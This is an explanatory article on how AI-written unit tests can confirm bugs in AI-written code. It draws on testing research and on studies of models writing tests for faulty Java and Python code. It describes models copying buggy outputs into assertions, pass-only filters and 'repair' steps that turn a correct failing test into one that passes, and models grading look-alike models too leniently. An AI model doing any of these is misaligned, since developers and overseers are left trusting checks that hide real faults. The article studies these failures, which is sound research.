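# AI-generated tests that confirm bugs in AI-generated code

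## What a unit test checks and where its expected result comes from

A unit test is a short program that runs one piece of another program, usually a single function, on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected value. The test passes if the two match. Otherwise it fails, and a programmer looks for the cause. Software projects collect these tests and rerun them after each change. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Unit Testing*, cite an estimate that writing unit tests takes more than 15 percent of developers' time. Large language models, the systems behind chat and coding assistants, now write unit tests on request, often after reading the code that the tests are supposed to check.

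When a language model writes a test for code that contains a bug, it may record the buggy result as the expected one. Such a *bug-confirming test* passes on the faulty code and fails once somebody fixes it. Understanding how these tests arise requires some knowledge of where expected results come from, which software testing researchers were studying decades before language models could write code.

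### A test in three lines

Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, a review of 83 studies, explain testing with a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except for century years, which qualify only if 400 divides them. So 2000 was a leap year and 1900 was not. In the programming language Python, a test of such a function could look like this:

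```
year = 1900
result = is_leap_year(year)
assert result == False
```

The first line sets the input and the second runs the function on it. The third line is the *assertion*, the statement that fails when the result differs from what the test's writer expects. The source of the expected value `False` is the *test oracle*. Here it is the calendar rule, but it could also be a written specification, a person who knows the answer, or another program that does the same job.

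Suppose the programmer forgot the rule for century years, so the function returns `True` for 1900. The test correctly fails. But suppose the test's writer had instead run the function on 1900 without consulting the calendar rule, seen `True`, and written `assert result == True`. That test has the same form and input, but it passes. Someone who reads only the assertion cannot tell whether the expected value came from the calendar rule or from the function's output.

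### The oracle problem

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, the standard survey of the subject by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behavior, and traces the term to work by William Howden in 1978. Its central criticism is that researchers had spent nearly four decades on generating test inputs automatically, with real success, but none of those advances helped anyone check the outputs. For example, a computer can run `is_leap_year` on every year from 1 to 10,000 in well under a second, but this doesn't show which of the ten thousand answers are right.

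Notation from the same survey describes the problem with copied answers precisely. Let *G* be the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that is always right, and let *D* be the oracle that a tester actually has. Each either accepts an observed behavior *a* or does not. *D* is *sound* if *D(a)* implies *G(a)*, meaning that everything it accepts is correct, and *complete* if *G(a)* implies *D(a)*, meaning that it accepts everything correct. The assertion that 1900 is a leap year is neither, because it accepts the wrong answer and rejects the right one. A test that confirms a bug therefore does more harm than one that merely misses it, because it also fails when the program is correct.

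Where can the right answer come from, then? Mughal and Bilal sort oracles by what a person would point to when defending a verdict, and arrive at seven sources:

- a specification, formal or in ordinary language
- the current code, or the tests that already exist for it
- a separate program that should give the same results
- an earlier version of the same program
- criteria that a person supplies
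- obvious signs of failure, such as a crash
- the language model's own learned knowledge, with nothing outside the model to consult

Just over half of the studies in Mughal and Bilal's review reach a verdict without a specification. These studies' methods can therefore be used on the large amount of code that has none, but they leave little to consult when someone disputes a result. Mughal and Bilal present their ordering of the sources of expected results as a conceptual argument about trust, not a finding based on error rates, and they grant that a bad specification can be a poorer guide than a well-tested program. They are definite that an oracle that treats the current code as correct will catch later changes to that code but cannot catch a bug already in it.

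### Present bugs and later changes

A *regression test* shows when a program's existing behavior has changed, whether or not that behavior was right. This is useful because programmers often add features and reorganize code, and any of these changes can break something that used to work. A record of what the program did before is enough to detect the break.

Some programmers deliberately take expected results from the code itself. Michael Feathers, who wrote a well-known book on maintaining old software, coined the name *characterization test* for a test that describes what code actually does, as Packt's *Characterization Tests* recounts. ploeh blog's *Empirical Characterization Testing* (2025) reproduces his recipe. The programmer first gets the code to run inside a test and writes an assertion that is sure to fail. The failure message shows what the code returned. The programmer copies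 that value into the assertion so that the test passes, then repeats the process with another input. Feathers's reason, reported in *quote characterization tests* (2016), is that what nearly every old system does matters more than what it was supposed to do, because people have come to rely on its behavior. ploeh blog warns that nothing guarantees the recorded behavior is correct or desirable.

*Simulation-Driven Automated End-to-End Test and Oracle Inference* (2023), which describes work at Meta, notes that regression testing does not apply to new functionality, because there is no previous behavior to compare with. The expected result in a test of a new function therefore has to come from what the function should do. If it comes from what the function currently does, the test can detect later changes in behavior but cannot reveal bugs that are already there.

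Before language models, test generators mostly took their expected results from the code, and their makers said so. *Automatic Generation of Unit Regression Tests* describes the basic procedure: run the current version on an input, query the resulting state, turn each answer into an assertion, and rerun the test on later versions.

EvoSuite, a widely studied test generator for Java, uses a genetic algorithm to evolve a population of candidate test suites, keeping and recombining those that execute more of the program. It adds assertions only after this search. Fraser, Staats and colleagues (2015) explain in *Does Automated Unit Test Generation Really Help Software Testers?* that EvoSuite assumes no specification, so its assertions reflect observed behavior. The tester has to compare each suggested assertion with the intended behavior and correct the wrong ones.

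Randoop, another Java test generator, builds random sequences of method calls, using values from earlier sequences as inputs, then runs each new sequence and classifies it. The manual of Randoop (2024) describes two output files. One holds error-revealing tests, in which the code breaks a general rule for Java programs, such as that an object must equal itself. The other holds regression tests that "assert the current behavior of the code under test". In the manual's example, Randoop creates an empty set, checks whether it contains the number 100, gets `false`, and records `false` as the expected value. That value is correct, but if a bug had made the call return `true`, Randoop would have recorded `true`, since no general rule covers the case. By default, it also treats a thrown exception (Java's signal that an operation has failed) as correct behavior, because it cannot distinguish a bug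 from a misuse of the method.

A user of either tool can find out from its documentation where the expected values came from. With a language model, the user can't tell from the test, because the assertion looks the same whether the model took the expected value from a comment, the function's name, general knowledge or tracing the code. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, point out that when the code is the main available description of what a program should do, the model may infer its assertions from the code. Many tools add a *pass-only filter*, which keeps a generated test only if it passes on the current code.

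### The four outcomes

Researchers can run a test on two versions of the same code to find out whether the test confirms a bug or reveals it. One version contains the bug. The other, the *reference version*, is the repaired or original code that the study treats as correct. There are four possible outcomes.

| | Passes on the reference version | Fails on the reference version |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes on the faulty version** | Non-distinguishing test | Bug-confirming test |
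| **Fails on the faulty version** | Bug-revealing test | Invalid test |

A non-distinguishing test provides no information about the bug. The leap-year function without its century rule still gives the right answer for 2024, so a test on 2024 passes before and after the repair. An invalid test fails on both versions, perhaps because its expected value is wrong in a way unrelated to the bug, or because it needs a file that does not exist.

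Researchers have not settled on names for these outcomes. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, call bug-confirming tests "misguided" or "false negatives", bug-revealing tests "effective" or "true positives", non-distinguishing tests "true negatives", and invalid tests "false positives". Charoosaei and colleagues call the same four types, in the same order, "fault-enforcing", "fault-revealing", "weak" and "invalid".

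Researchers get pairs of faulty and working versions of a program either from past bug fixes or by adding faults to working code. Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from open-source Java projects, stores the code before and after each repair, and its version 3.0 holds 854 bugs from 17 projects. A small change made to introduce a fault, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", is called an *injected fault*, or mutant. Researchers can easily make thousands of mutants, but these are only a substitute for the mistakes programmers really make. Some mutants are not faults at all, because the altered program behaves exactly like the original on every input, and no general procedure can detect all of these.

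Both methods also assume that the reference version is right. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls it unreasonable to assume that a software system has one true oracle, because engineers may disagree about correct behavior. The paper still assumes agreement for each test and version in order to define its terms. The experiments on known bugs make much the same assumption.

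### An example: the text "abc" in two containers

Zhao and colleagues open their study with an example from real code, bug number 14 from the Commons Lang project in Defects4J (Lang-14). Commons Lang is a library of Java helper functions maintained by the Apache Software Foundation. One of its methods, `StringUtils.equals`, should report whether two pieces of text have the same content.

In Java, a `String` holds fixed text, while a `StringBuilder` holds text the program can edit. Both belong to a general type, `CharSequence`, and `StringUtils.equals` accepts any two objects of that type, here called `cs1` and `cs2`. The faulty version ran `cs1.equals(cs2)`. When `cs1` is a `String`, this comparison returns true only if `cs2` is also a `String` with the same characters, so the method reported the `String` "abc" and a `StringBuilder` holding "abc" as unequal. The repaired version compares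 the characters themselves.

A language model that reads the faulty version and a tester who works from the method's purpose could write these two tests:

| | Bug-confirming test | Bug-revealing test |
|---|---|---|
| **First text** | `String a = "abc";` | `String a = "abc";` |
| **Second text** | `StringBuilder b = new StringBuilder("abc");` | `StringBuilder b = new StringBuilder("abc");` |
| **Assertion** | `assertFalse(StringUtils.equals(a, b));` | `assertTrue(StringUtils.equals(a, b));` |
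| **On the faulty version** | Passes | Fails |
| **On the repaired version** | Fails | Passes |

The two tests differ by one word. The bug-confirming test could seem reasonable, because a Java programmer who knows how `String` handles comparisons with other objects could read the faulty line and mistake the result for a design decision.

Evidence to the contrary existed outside the method's code. Apache Commons' *LANG-786*, the bug report for this fault, quotes Java's own documentation, which notes that the result of comparing two `CharSequence` objects is generally undefined. Error Prone's *UndefinedEquals*, the documentation of an automatic checker for Java code, warns that such comparisons may return false where the programmer expected equality. mbenson (2012) repaired the method and changed its test file together in *Revision 1234915*, on 23 January 2012.

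The same mistake turned up in a sister library, where an existing unit test had failed to catch it. According to Apache Commons' *JaroWinklerSimilarity uses Object.equals to test for equality*, the test passed because it used the same `String` on both sides of the comparison. When the person reporting the bug wrapped the text in another kind of `CharSequence`, the test failed. This small change of input turned a non-distinguishing test into a bug-revealing one.

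A reference version lacks one particular bug but may well have others. The repaired `StringUtils.equals`, for example, crashed in release 3.4 when comparing "foo" with "foobar" if either text was in a container other than a `String`, according to Apache Commons' *StringUtils#equals fails with Index OOBE on non-Strings with identical leading prefix*.

### Coverage

Developers seldom have a repaired version to compare with, so they often judge their tests by *coverage*, the share of code lines or branches (the paths a program can take at a decision point) that the tests execute. Low coverage is informative because a test can't expose a bug in a line it never runs. High coverage is harder to interpret because it doesn't depend on what the tests assert. Both tests of `StringUtils.equals` call the method with the same two texts, so on the faulty version they execute the same lines of it and have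 the same coverage. Deleting the assertion from either test would not change the method's coverage.

A generator such as EvoSuite searches for tests with high coverage, and that search has no access to the programmer's intent. Chu, Feng and colleagues (2026) make this point about coverage goals in general in *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation*, a survey of 178 publications. Two experiments by Fraser and colleagues showed the practical effect. They involved 97 people in total, some of whom wrote tests by hand while others had EvoSuite's help. The tool raised coverage by up to 300 percent but did not measurably increase the number of bugs people found. Those results predate language models, but coverage is still calculated the same way.

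Fault injection is a stricter measure than coverage because it depends on the tests' assertions. The tester makes many small changes to the code, one at a time, and counts how many cause a test to fail. But this method still starts from the current code. If a change makes the faulty `StringUtils.equals` return true for the two texts, the bug-confirming test fails and counts as detecting a fault, even if that change fixes the bug.

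## Why agreement between code and tests from one source is weak evidence

A passing test shows that the code's output matches what the test's writer expected for one input. The match is weaker evidence that the code is correct when both could easily have been wrong in the same way. When a language model writes both the code and the tests, they can share an error in three ways, and a remedy for one may not prevent the others.

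### Three routes to a bug-confirming test

The model can copy a test's expected value from the code. Given the faulty leap-year function, it may assert `True` for 1900 even though it would have answered correctly if asked directly whether 1900 was a leap year. Hiding the code while the model writes the tests should prevent this, because the expected value then has to come from the task description or from what the model learned in training.

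Hiding the code from the model while it writes the tests doesn't help against a *shared misreading*, where the model misunderstands the task in the same way in both. Suppose somebody asks for a function that closes accounts "after 30 days without a login", meaning on day 30, but the model takes it to mean day 31. If the same model writes tests from that sentence in a new conversation, without seeing the code, it may well expect day 31 again. The expected result has to come from a source that doesn't share the mistake, such as the person who made the request, a specification with worked examples, or possibly a different model.

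A pass-only filter can hide a bug even when the model understands the task. Suppose the model correctly expects `False` for 1900. The test fails on the faulty function, so the tool deletes it, while any test that expects `True` passes and stays. If the tool instead asks the model to repair failing tests, the model can easily make this one pass by changing `False` to `True`. A better model would not help, because the filter deletes every test that reveals the bug. The remedy is to keep the failing tests and have someone decide whether the code or the test is wrong.

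These routes can also combine. A tool might hide the code from the model and get good tests from the task description, but then discard the tests that fail, which cancels the benefit of hiding the code.

### What a pass adds to confidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much a pass should raise confidence in a program. Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, of which 800 are correct, and that correct programs always pass their tests. If the tests catch 25 percent of the 200 faulty programs, 50 programs fail and 950 pass. Of those 950, 800 are correct, so a pass raises the probability that a program is correct from 80 percent to about 84.2 percent.

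In general, let *p* be the share of programs that are correct before testing and *d* the fault-detection rate, meaning the share of faulty programs that the tests catch. Then:

```
P(correct | pass) = p / (p + (1 - p)(1 - d))
```

With *p* at 80 percent, the formula gives these results:

| Share of faulty programs caught | Faulty programs that still pass, out of 200 | Share of passing programs that are correct |
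|---|---|---|
| 0% (strict pass-only filter) | 200 | 80.0% |
| 14% | 172 | 82.3% |
| 25% | 150 | 84.2% |
| 80% | 40 | 95.2% |

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) reports a rate of 14 percent when models wrote tests after seeing faulty code and 25 percent when they worked from the task description alone. The table's other inputs are invented. The paper's rates were measured on deliberately hard faults, and tests would probably catch a larger share of ordinary ones, so the table illustrates the reasoning and doesn't estimate the reliability of any real tool.

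If a strict filter keeps only the tests that a program passes, every program ends up with passing tests, whether or not it is correct. A developer who was 80 percent confident that the program was correct should therefore still be exactly 80 percent confident after seeing dozens of tests pass.

The same calculation is simpler in odds. Before testing, the odds that a program is correct are 4 to 1, and a pass multiplies them by 1/(1 − *d*), where *d* is the share of faulty programs the tests catch. The multiplier is 1.33 when *d* is 25 percent and 5 when it is 80 percent, however good the code was before testing. If a stronger model got 95 percent of programs right, a pass on tests with a 25 percent detection rate would raise confidence only from 95 to 96.2 percent, and nearly all of that confidence would come from the model's record.

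The assumption that correct programs always pass is optimistic, because generated tests sometimes contain wrong expected values. If the tests failed 25 percent of both the correct and the faulty programs, 600 correct and 150 faulty programs would pass. Correct programs would make up 80 percent of those that passed, the same share as before testing, so a pass would provide no evidence that a program is correct.

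### When both sources make the same mistake

The detection rate depends heavily on whether the test's writer makes mistakes on the same tasks as the code's writer. For example, one source might write the code and another supply the expected result, each wrong on 10 percent of tasks. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.10 × 0.10 = 1 percent of tasks. But if the second source is wrong on 60 percent of the tasks the first gets wrong, both are wrong on 0.10 × 0.60 = 6 percent. These numbers are illustrative too.

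Assume for simplicity that when two sources are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer, as they must when the answer is yes or no. Over 1,000 tasks, independent sources disagree 180 times and share a mistake 10 times, while the correlated sources disagree 80 times and share a mistake 60 times. A developer who uses the correlated pair therefore sees fewer than half as many failing tests and has six times as many undetected bugs. Agreement raises the chance of being right from 90 percent for either source alone to 98.8 percent if their errors are independent, but only to 93.5 percent if they are correlated.

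Adding tests doesn't necessarily solve this. If a model has the wrong rule for when an account should close, it can write fifty tests of the closing date that all use that rule.

### Multi-version programming in the 1980s

Engineers met this problem long before language models, in *multi-version programming* (also called N-version programming). Several teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the result most of them produce. Voting works very well if the versions fail independently, because two versions would then rarely fail on the same input.

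*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes how widely people relied on the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. The Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed by too much. Some proponents also suggested testing software by running two versions on many inputs and assuming the output was correct whenever they agreed, so nobody had to work out the right answers. Developers make a similar inference when they trust a model's code because it passes tests written by the same model.

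Knight and Leveson tested the assumption with 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a program to determine from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with each other. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set could have removed the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared 241 output values per input with those of a heavily tested reference program.

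Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas independent failures would have produced about 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). The gap is about 100 standard deviations. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. One of these faults was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A programmer can do this by checking whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student handled only one of these cases. As a result, one program failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs. A student who forgot a case when writing the program would probably not have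 thought to test it either.

Knight and Leveson suggest several explanations for the shared faults. Some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Compilers and routine testing may also catch individual slips more readily than common misconceptions, which would leave a larger proportion of shared faults in finished programs. Knight and Leveson do not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct.

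The study covered one problem, and the programs were at most about 1,000 lines long, written mostly by students with less than a year of outside programming experience. Proponents of multi-version programming disputed the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it. In the original paper, Knight and Leveson did not reject the method, but concluded that multiple versions may be less reliable than they would be if the versions failed independently, and that people should put off using them in systems where a failure could endanger lives until there was more evidence.

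### Why separate teams fail together

A model by two NASA researchers explains how people who never communicate can still make correlated mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagine a large population of programmers who could write a given program. For each input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the share of them whose program would fail on it. An easy input has a θ near zero, and a hard one has a higher θ. Now pick two programmers at random and run their programs on a random input:

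```
P(one program fails)   = average of θ
P(both programs fail)  = average of θ²
                       = (average of θ)² + variance of θ
```

If two programs failed independently, the chance that both fail on a random input would be (average of θ)², where θ is the chance that a program fails on a given input. The actual chance is higher by the variance of θ, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Any variation in difficulty therefore makes joint failures more common than independence predicts, even if the programmers work in complete isolation.

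Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with coins. Two similar coins each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails together with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 that independence would give.

Difficulty alone can also produce the 6 percent in the earlier calculation. Suppose one task in six is hard, and each source gets 60 percent of the hard tasks wrong and all the others right. Each source is then wrong on 10 percent of tasks. When one is wrong, the task must be hard, so the other is also wrong 60 percent of the time, and both are wrong on 6 percent of all tasks. Hiding the code from a test writer therefore prevents copying but doesn't make the test an independent check.

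When programs tend to fail on the same inputs, a majority vote can be much less reliable than independence would predict. Eckhardt and Lee assumed a population of programs that fail on average twice in 10,000 inputs, with nearly all failures concentrated on about 1 percent of the inputs. A majority vote would need 17 versions to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, while the formula for independent failures gives five. On any inputs where more than half of the programmers fail, adding versions makes the vote worse. Eckhardt and Lee chose these distributions for illustration because they had almost no data on how difficulty varies in practice.

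### Correlated errors among language models

Language models have more in common than two groups of students do, because their training data overlaps. Two 2025 studies compared language models' mistakes on multiple-choice questions, which make it easy to see whether two models chose the same wrong answer.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analyzed the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. On the smaller leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent for random guesses among the wrong options. (This figure measures something different from the 60 percent in the calculation above.) On the larger one, they matched 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 12.7 percent by chance. Models from the same company had more similar errors.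 More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies.

Kim and colleagues also had models grade each other's answers. The grader tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. A model that checks code against its own expected results can make the same mistake.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached similar conclusions with a measure that subtracts the agreement two models would show by chance, given their accuracy. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more capable models made more similar mistakes. All nine models they tested as graders also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled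 for accuracy. The two studies draw partly on the same leaderboard, so they aren't fully independent evidence. Also, a multiple-choice question offers far fewer ways to be wrong than a program does.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had 12 models solve 224 contest-style problems in five programming languages, then checked which solutions failed the same tests. Solutions failed together far more often than chance would explain. The researchers also simulated voting among three or five solutions. Voting achieved 43 or 44 percent of the reliability gain that independent failures would have allowed, but less than 30 percent when all the solutions came from one model. Using different models helped much more than changing the programming language or the prompt.

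In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with AI coding agents, which are programs that let a language model write, run and revise code. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. When these were run on a million random inputs, two or more failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if they failed independently.

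Shape of Code broke these results down by language and counted 426 joint failures among the Pascal programs, 424 among the Python ones and 424 among the Rust ones. Only 429 inputs caused joint failures in total, so nearly all of them must have done so in all three languages. The mistakes evidently came from how the models interpreted the problem, and changing the language did little to vary them. Ron and colleagues traced most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, although Knight and Leveson had thought that none of the common faults they found came from ambiguity in it.

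The versions still differed enough that a majority vote of three cut failures by two thirds, from an average of 387 per million inputs for a single program to 131. If the three programs had been independent, with similar failure rates, the vote would have failed less than once per million inputs on average.

These experiments show that separately generated answers, including answers from different companies' models, share many more mistakes than they would by chance. None of the experiments compared a program with a test, but the overlap is likely to be at the high end when one model writes both the code and the expected results.

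### When agreement does carry information

There is good evidence that a model's own tests can help find correct programs. *CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a method in which a model generates around 100 solutions to a programming problem and, separately, up to 500 tests. The model writes the tests from the task description and an empty function, so it can't copy expected values from a solution.

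CodeT then runs every solution on every test and groups together the solutions that pass exactly the same tests. Each group's score is the number of solutions in it multiplied by the number of tests they pass. For example, a group of two solutions that pass the same three tests scores 6, so it ranks above a single solution that passes four tests and scores 4. CodeT picks a solution from the group with the highest score.

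On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, this raised the share of problems solved from 47.0 percent for a solution chosen at random to 65.8 percent, using the strongest of the five models tested. On introductory problems from another collection, the share rose from 27.2 to 34.6 percent. On competition problems, it rose only from 1.8 to 2.2 percent.

One of the HumanEval problems shows why CodeT counts solutions as well as tests. The task was to check whether every number in a list is below a threshold. A group of 30 solutions that got the boundary wrong passed 226 tests, and a group of 61 correct solutions passed only 218. Counting only the tests passed would have selected a wrong program. CodeT selected the correct group because it contained about twice as many solutions.

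Chen and colleagues write that the method assumes the solutions and tests are independent random samples from the model, and that incorrect solutions vary enough that two of them seldom agree by chance. They acknowledge that the second assumption doesn't always hold. Another problem, which was awkwardly worded, required the sum of the first and last values of a list. Four solutions based on a misreading added up the entire list and passed the same 138 tests, for a score of 552 (4 × 138). Three other solutions passed the same 158 tests but scored 474, so CodeT chose one of the four that added up the entire list.

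With one of the weaker models, CodeT chose a wrong solution over a correct one on 53 of the 164 problems. The researchers attributed about 20 percent of these cases to issues such as unclear descriptions and missed edge cases, and the rest to the model's failure to understand the task. The strongest model produced at least one correct solution among its 100 attempts for 92.1 percent of the problems, but on about a quarter of all problems CodeT still chose a wrong solution when a correct one was available.

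Agreement between a model's code and its tests is therefore informative only under certain conditions. The model has to write the tests without seeing the code. It has to produce many solutions and many tests. The procedure has to let tests fail, because failures separate one group of solutions from another. Most importantly, the model has to understand the task correctly more often than it misunderstands it in any one way. A developer who asks an assistant for one function and then for a few tests in the same conversation meets none of the first three conditions, and usually can't tell whether the model has understood the task.

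Meeting these conditions also takes computing time. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026), which uses CodeT for comparison, allowed up to 500 tests per problem on an extended version of HumanEval but only 100 on a benchmark with longer problems, because generating them took so much computation. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) uses the same cross-checking to decide which generated tests are valid, and discards the others. This should remove many tests with random mistakes. But if most of the sampled solutions misread the problem in the same way, they will fail a correct test, and the procedure may discard it.

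## Experiments on known bugs: how often generated tests assert the faulty result

Zhao and colleagues had models write tests for code containing 233 real Java bugs and measured how often the models wrote tests that confirmed the bugs. Two projects that began in 2024 had already found that faulty code makes models worse at testing, but it was unclear from their measures how many tests confirmed bugs.

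### Findings from 2024

Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, tested whether models can judge assertions, using tests that EvoSuite had generated for 24 open-source Java projects. They gave the model a method, a test of it and one assertion, and asked for a one-word answer on whether the assertion was correct. In half of the cases they had injected a fault into the method. The fault shouldn't affect the answer, because an assertion that describes the intended behavior is correct whether or not the code behaves that way.

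All four models in the main experiment accepted fewer correct assertions when the code was faulty. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, accepted 60 percent of them when given the original class and 47 percent when given the faulty one. Across the four models and three amounts of context, the drop ranged from about 6 to 16 percentage points. In one case, the correct assertion checked that a method returns the largest Java `int`. The model rejected it because the method "is expected to return -2", which Konstantinou and colleagues traced to the faulty code. Warning GPT-4o-mini that the code might contain bugs did not change this pattern.

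The models did better when the test contained clues to the programmer's intent. On tests written by developers, GPT-4o-mini judged 62.5 percent of assertions correctly when it could see the whole class. After the researchers replaced the names of tests and variables with labels such as `test0` and `var0`, it judged 47.1 percent correctly.

The experiment shows that models often reject a correct answer when it conflicts with faulty code. The researchers did not derive the incorrect assertions from the injected faults, so the experiment doesn't measure how often models would propose the faulty result themselves.

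Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, had 11 models write tests for 470 short Python problems. Each model wrote tests from the task description alone, a correct or incorrect program alone, or the description and a program together. The incorrect programs were models' failed attempts at these problems.

The models wrote much worse tests when they saw an incorrect program than when they saw no program. With the description alone, about 72 percent of their tests passed on the correct program. Adding a correct program to the description raised this to 73.9 percent, and adding an incorrect one lowered it to 47.1 percent. The incorrect programs also reduced the share of bugs that the tests caught in a set of faulty programs, from 47.4 to 38.1 percent.

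Huang and colleagues report that on real projects, tests written from buggy code detected 47 percent fewer bugs than tests written from correct code. This figure is based on 41 bugs out of nearly 1,000, because the models wrote no correct tests for most of the others. The researchers also counted a set of tests only if every test in it passed on the correct code. When they counted each correct test separately, the gap was much smaller, with detection rates of 35.3 percent for tests written from correct code and 31.0 percent for tests from buggy code.

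### Why passing on faulty code is not enough

Huang and colleagues estimated how much incorrect code misled the models by counting the tests that passed on it. Of the tests the models wrote after seeing only an incorrect program, 34.8 percent passed on that program, compared with 26.3 percent of those written after seeing a correct one.

This count includes non-distinguishing tests, which pass on faulty code without asserting anything false. Among Zhao and colleagues' tests, 93.77 percent of those that passed on buggy code also passed on the repaired code. The 34.8 percent figure therefore overstates the share of tests that confirm bugs, though by an unknown amount. The bugs in Huang and colleagues' short programs probably affected more inputs than the Java bugs did, so a smaller share of their tests may have been non-distinguishing.

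Their other figures do allow a rough correction. A test that passes on the incorrect program is either non-distinguishing or bug-confirming, and a test that passes on the correct program is either non-distinguishing or bug-revealing. Subtracting the second share from the first cancels out the non-distinguishing tests:

```
bug-confirming share - bug-revealing share
  = share passing on incorrect code - share passing on correct code

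model saw correct code:    26.3 - 62.3 = -36.0
model saw incorrect code:  34.8 - 47.0 = -12.2
```

Incorrect code therefore shifted the balance toward bug-confirming tests by about 24 percentage points. The figures don't separate the part of this shift due to more bug-confirming tests from the part due to fewer bug-revealing ones.

### 318 methods with real bugs

Zhao and colleagues avoided the ambiguity by running every test on both versions. They selected 318 methods from all 17 projects in Defects4J. Eleven models from six companies wrote tests for each method. Two models ran both with and without *reasoning*, a mode in which the model works through a problem in writing before answering, so there were 13 configurations.

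The prompt contained the method and parts of its surroundings, such as the class's data fields and other methods. The researchers ran the experiment once with the buggy method and once with the repaired one. The average results per configuration were:

| | From buggy code | From repaired code |
|---|---|---|
| **Tests written** | 3,541 | 3,579 |
| **Bug-confirming tests** | 138 (3.84%) | 16 (0.46%) |
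| **Bug-revealing tests** | 104 (2.98%) | 304 (8.51%) |

The percentages are low because most tests never reach the bug. In Lang-14, for example, a test reaches it only by comparing a `String` with another kind of text container. About 58 percent of the tests written from buggy code did not distinguish the buggy version from the repaired one. Among all tests that did, 57 percent confirmed the bug when the model was given buggy code, compared with 5 percent when it was given repaired code.

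The results look more serious when counted by method. Given buggy code, an average configuration generated at least one bug-confirming test for 62 of the 318 methods and at least one bug-revealing test for 45. It generated neither for about two thirds of the methods. If a pass-only filter removed the failing tests, about 6 percent of the remaining tests would be bug-confirming.

The repaired method contains the right answer, so the difference between the two columns combines the harm done by faulty code with the help provided by correct code. Zhao and colleagues also tried withholding the method body without replacing it. Compared with showing the faulty code, this reduced the average number of methods with a bug-confirming test from 62 to 29 and raised the number with a bug-revealing test from 45 to 55. Faulty code therefore reduced bug detection much less than the comparison with repaired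 code suggests.

Letting the models revise their tests did not solve the problem. When a test written from buggy code failed to run, the researchers returned the error message and asked for a revision. After three rounds, the average configuration had gained 32 tests that confirmed bugs and only 18 that revealed them.

### How faulty code changes the probability of a test

A language model writes text in short pieces called *tokens*, and it assigns a probability to each possible next token. Zhao and colleagues used these probabilities to check whether buggy code makes a model more likely to write a given bug-confirming test. Their *sequence score* for a test *T*, given code *C*, is:

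```
S(T, C) = (1/|T|) × sum over i of log P(t_i | C, t_1, ..., t_(i-1))
```

Here |*T*| is the number of tokens in the test and *t_i* is the *i*th token. The formula averages the log probability of each token given the code and all earlier tokens. A score closer to zero means that the model assigns the test's tokens a higher probability on average.

The companies behind models such as Gemini and Claude do not provide the probabilities that this calculation needs, so Zhao and colleagues used three open models as scorers. Each scored only tests written by other companies' models, in case it favored a style similar to its own. The average scores from DeepSeek-V3, made by the Chinese company DeepSeek, were:

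| | Given buggy code | Given repaired code |
|---|---|---|
| **Bug-confirming tests** | −1.21 | −1.31 |
| **Bug-revealing tests** | −1.30 | −1.23 |

The model gave the bug-confirming tests a higher probability when it saw buggy code, and the bug-revealing tests a higher one when it saw repaired code. The difference of 0.10 is an average per token. If the logarithms are natural, it makes each token about 1.1 times as likely (*e*^0.10 ≈ 1.105). Over a test of 100 tokens, the differences add up to 10, which makes the exact text of the test about 22,000 times as likely. This doesn't mean that the model would write bug-confirming tests 22,000 times as often, because it can express the same wrong expectation in many ways. Their share of all tests rose about eightfold in the main experiment.

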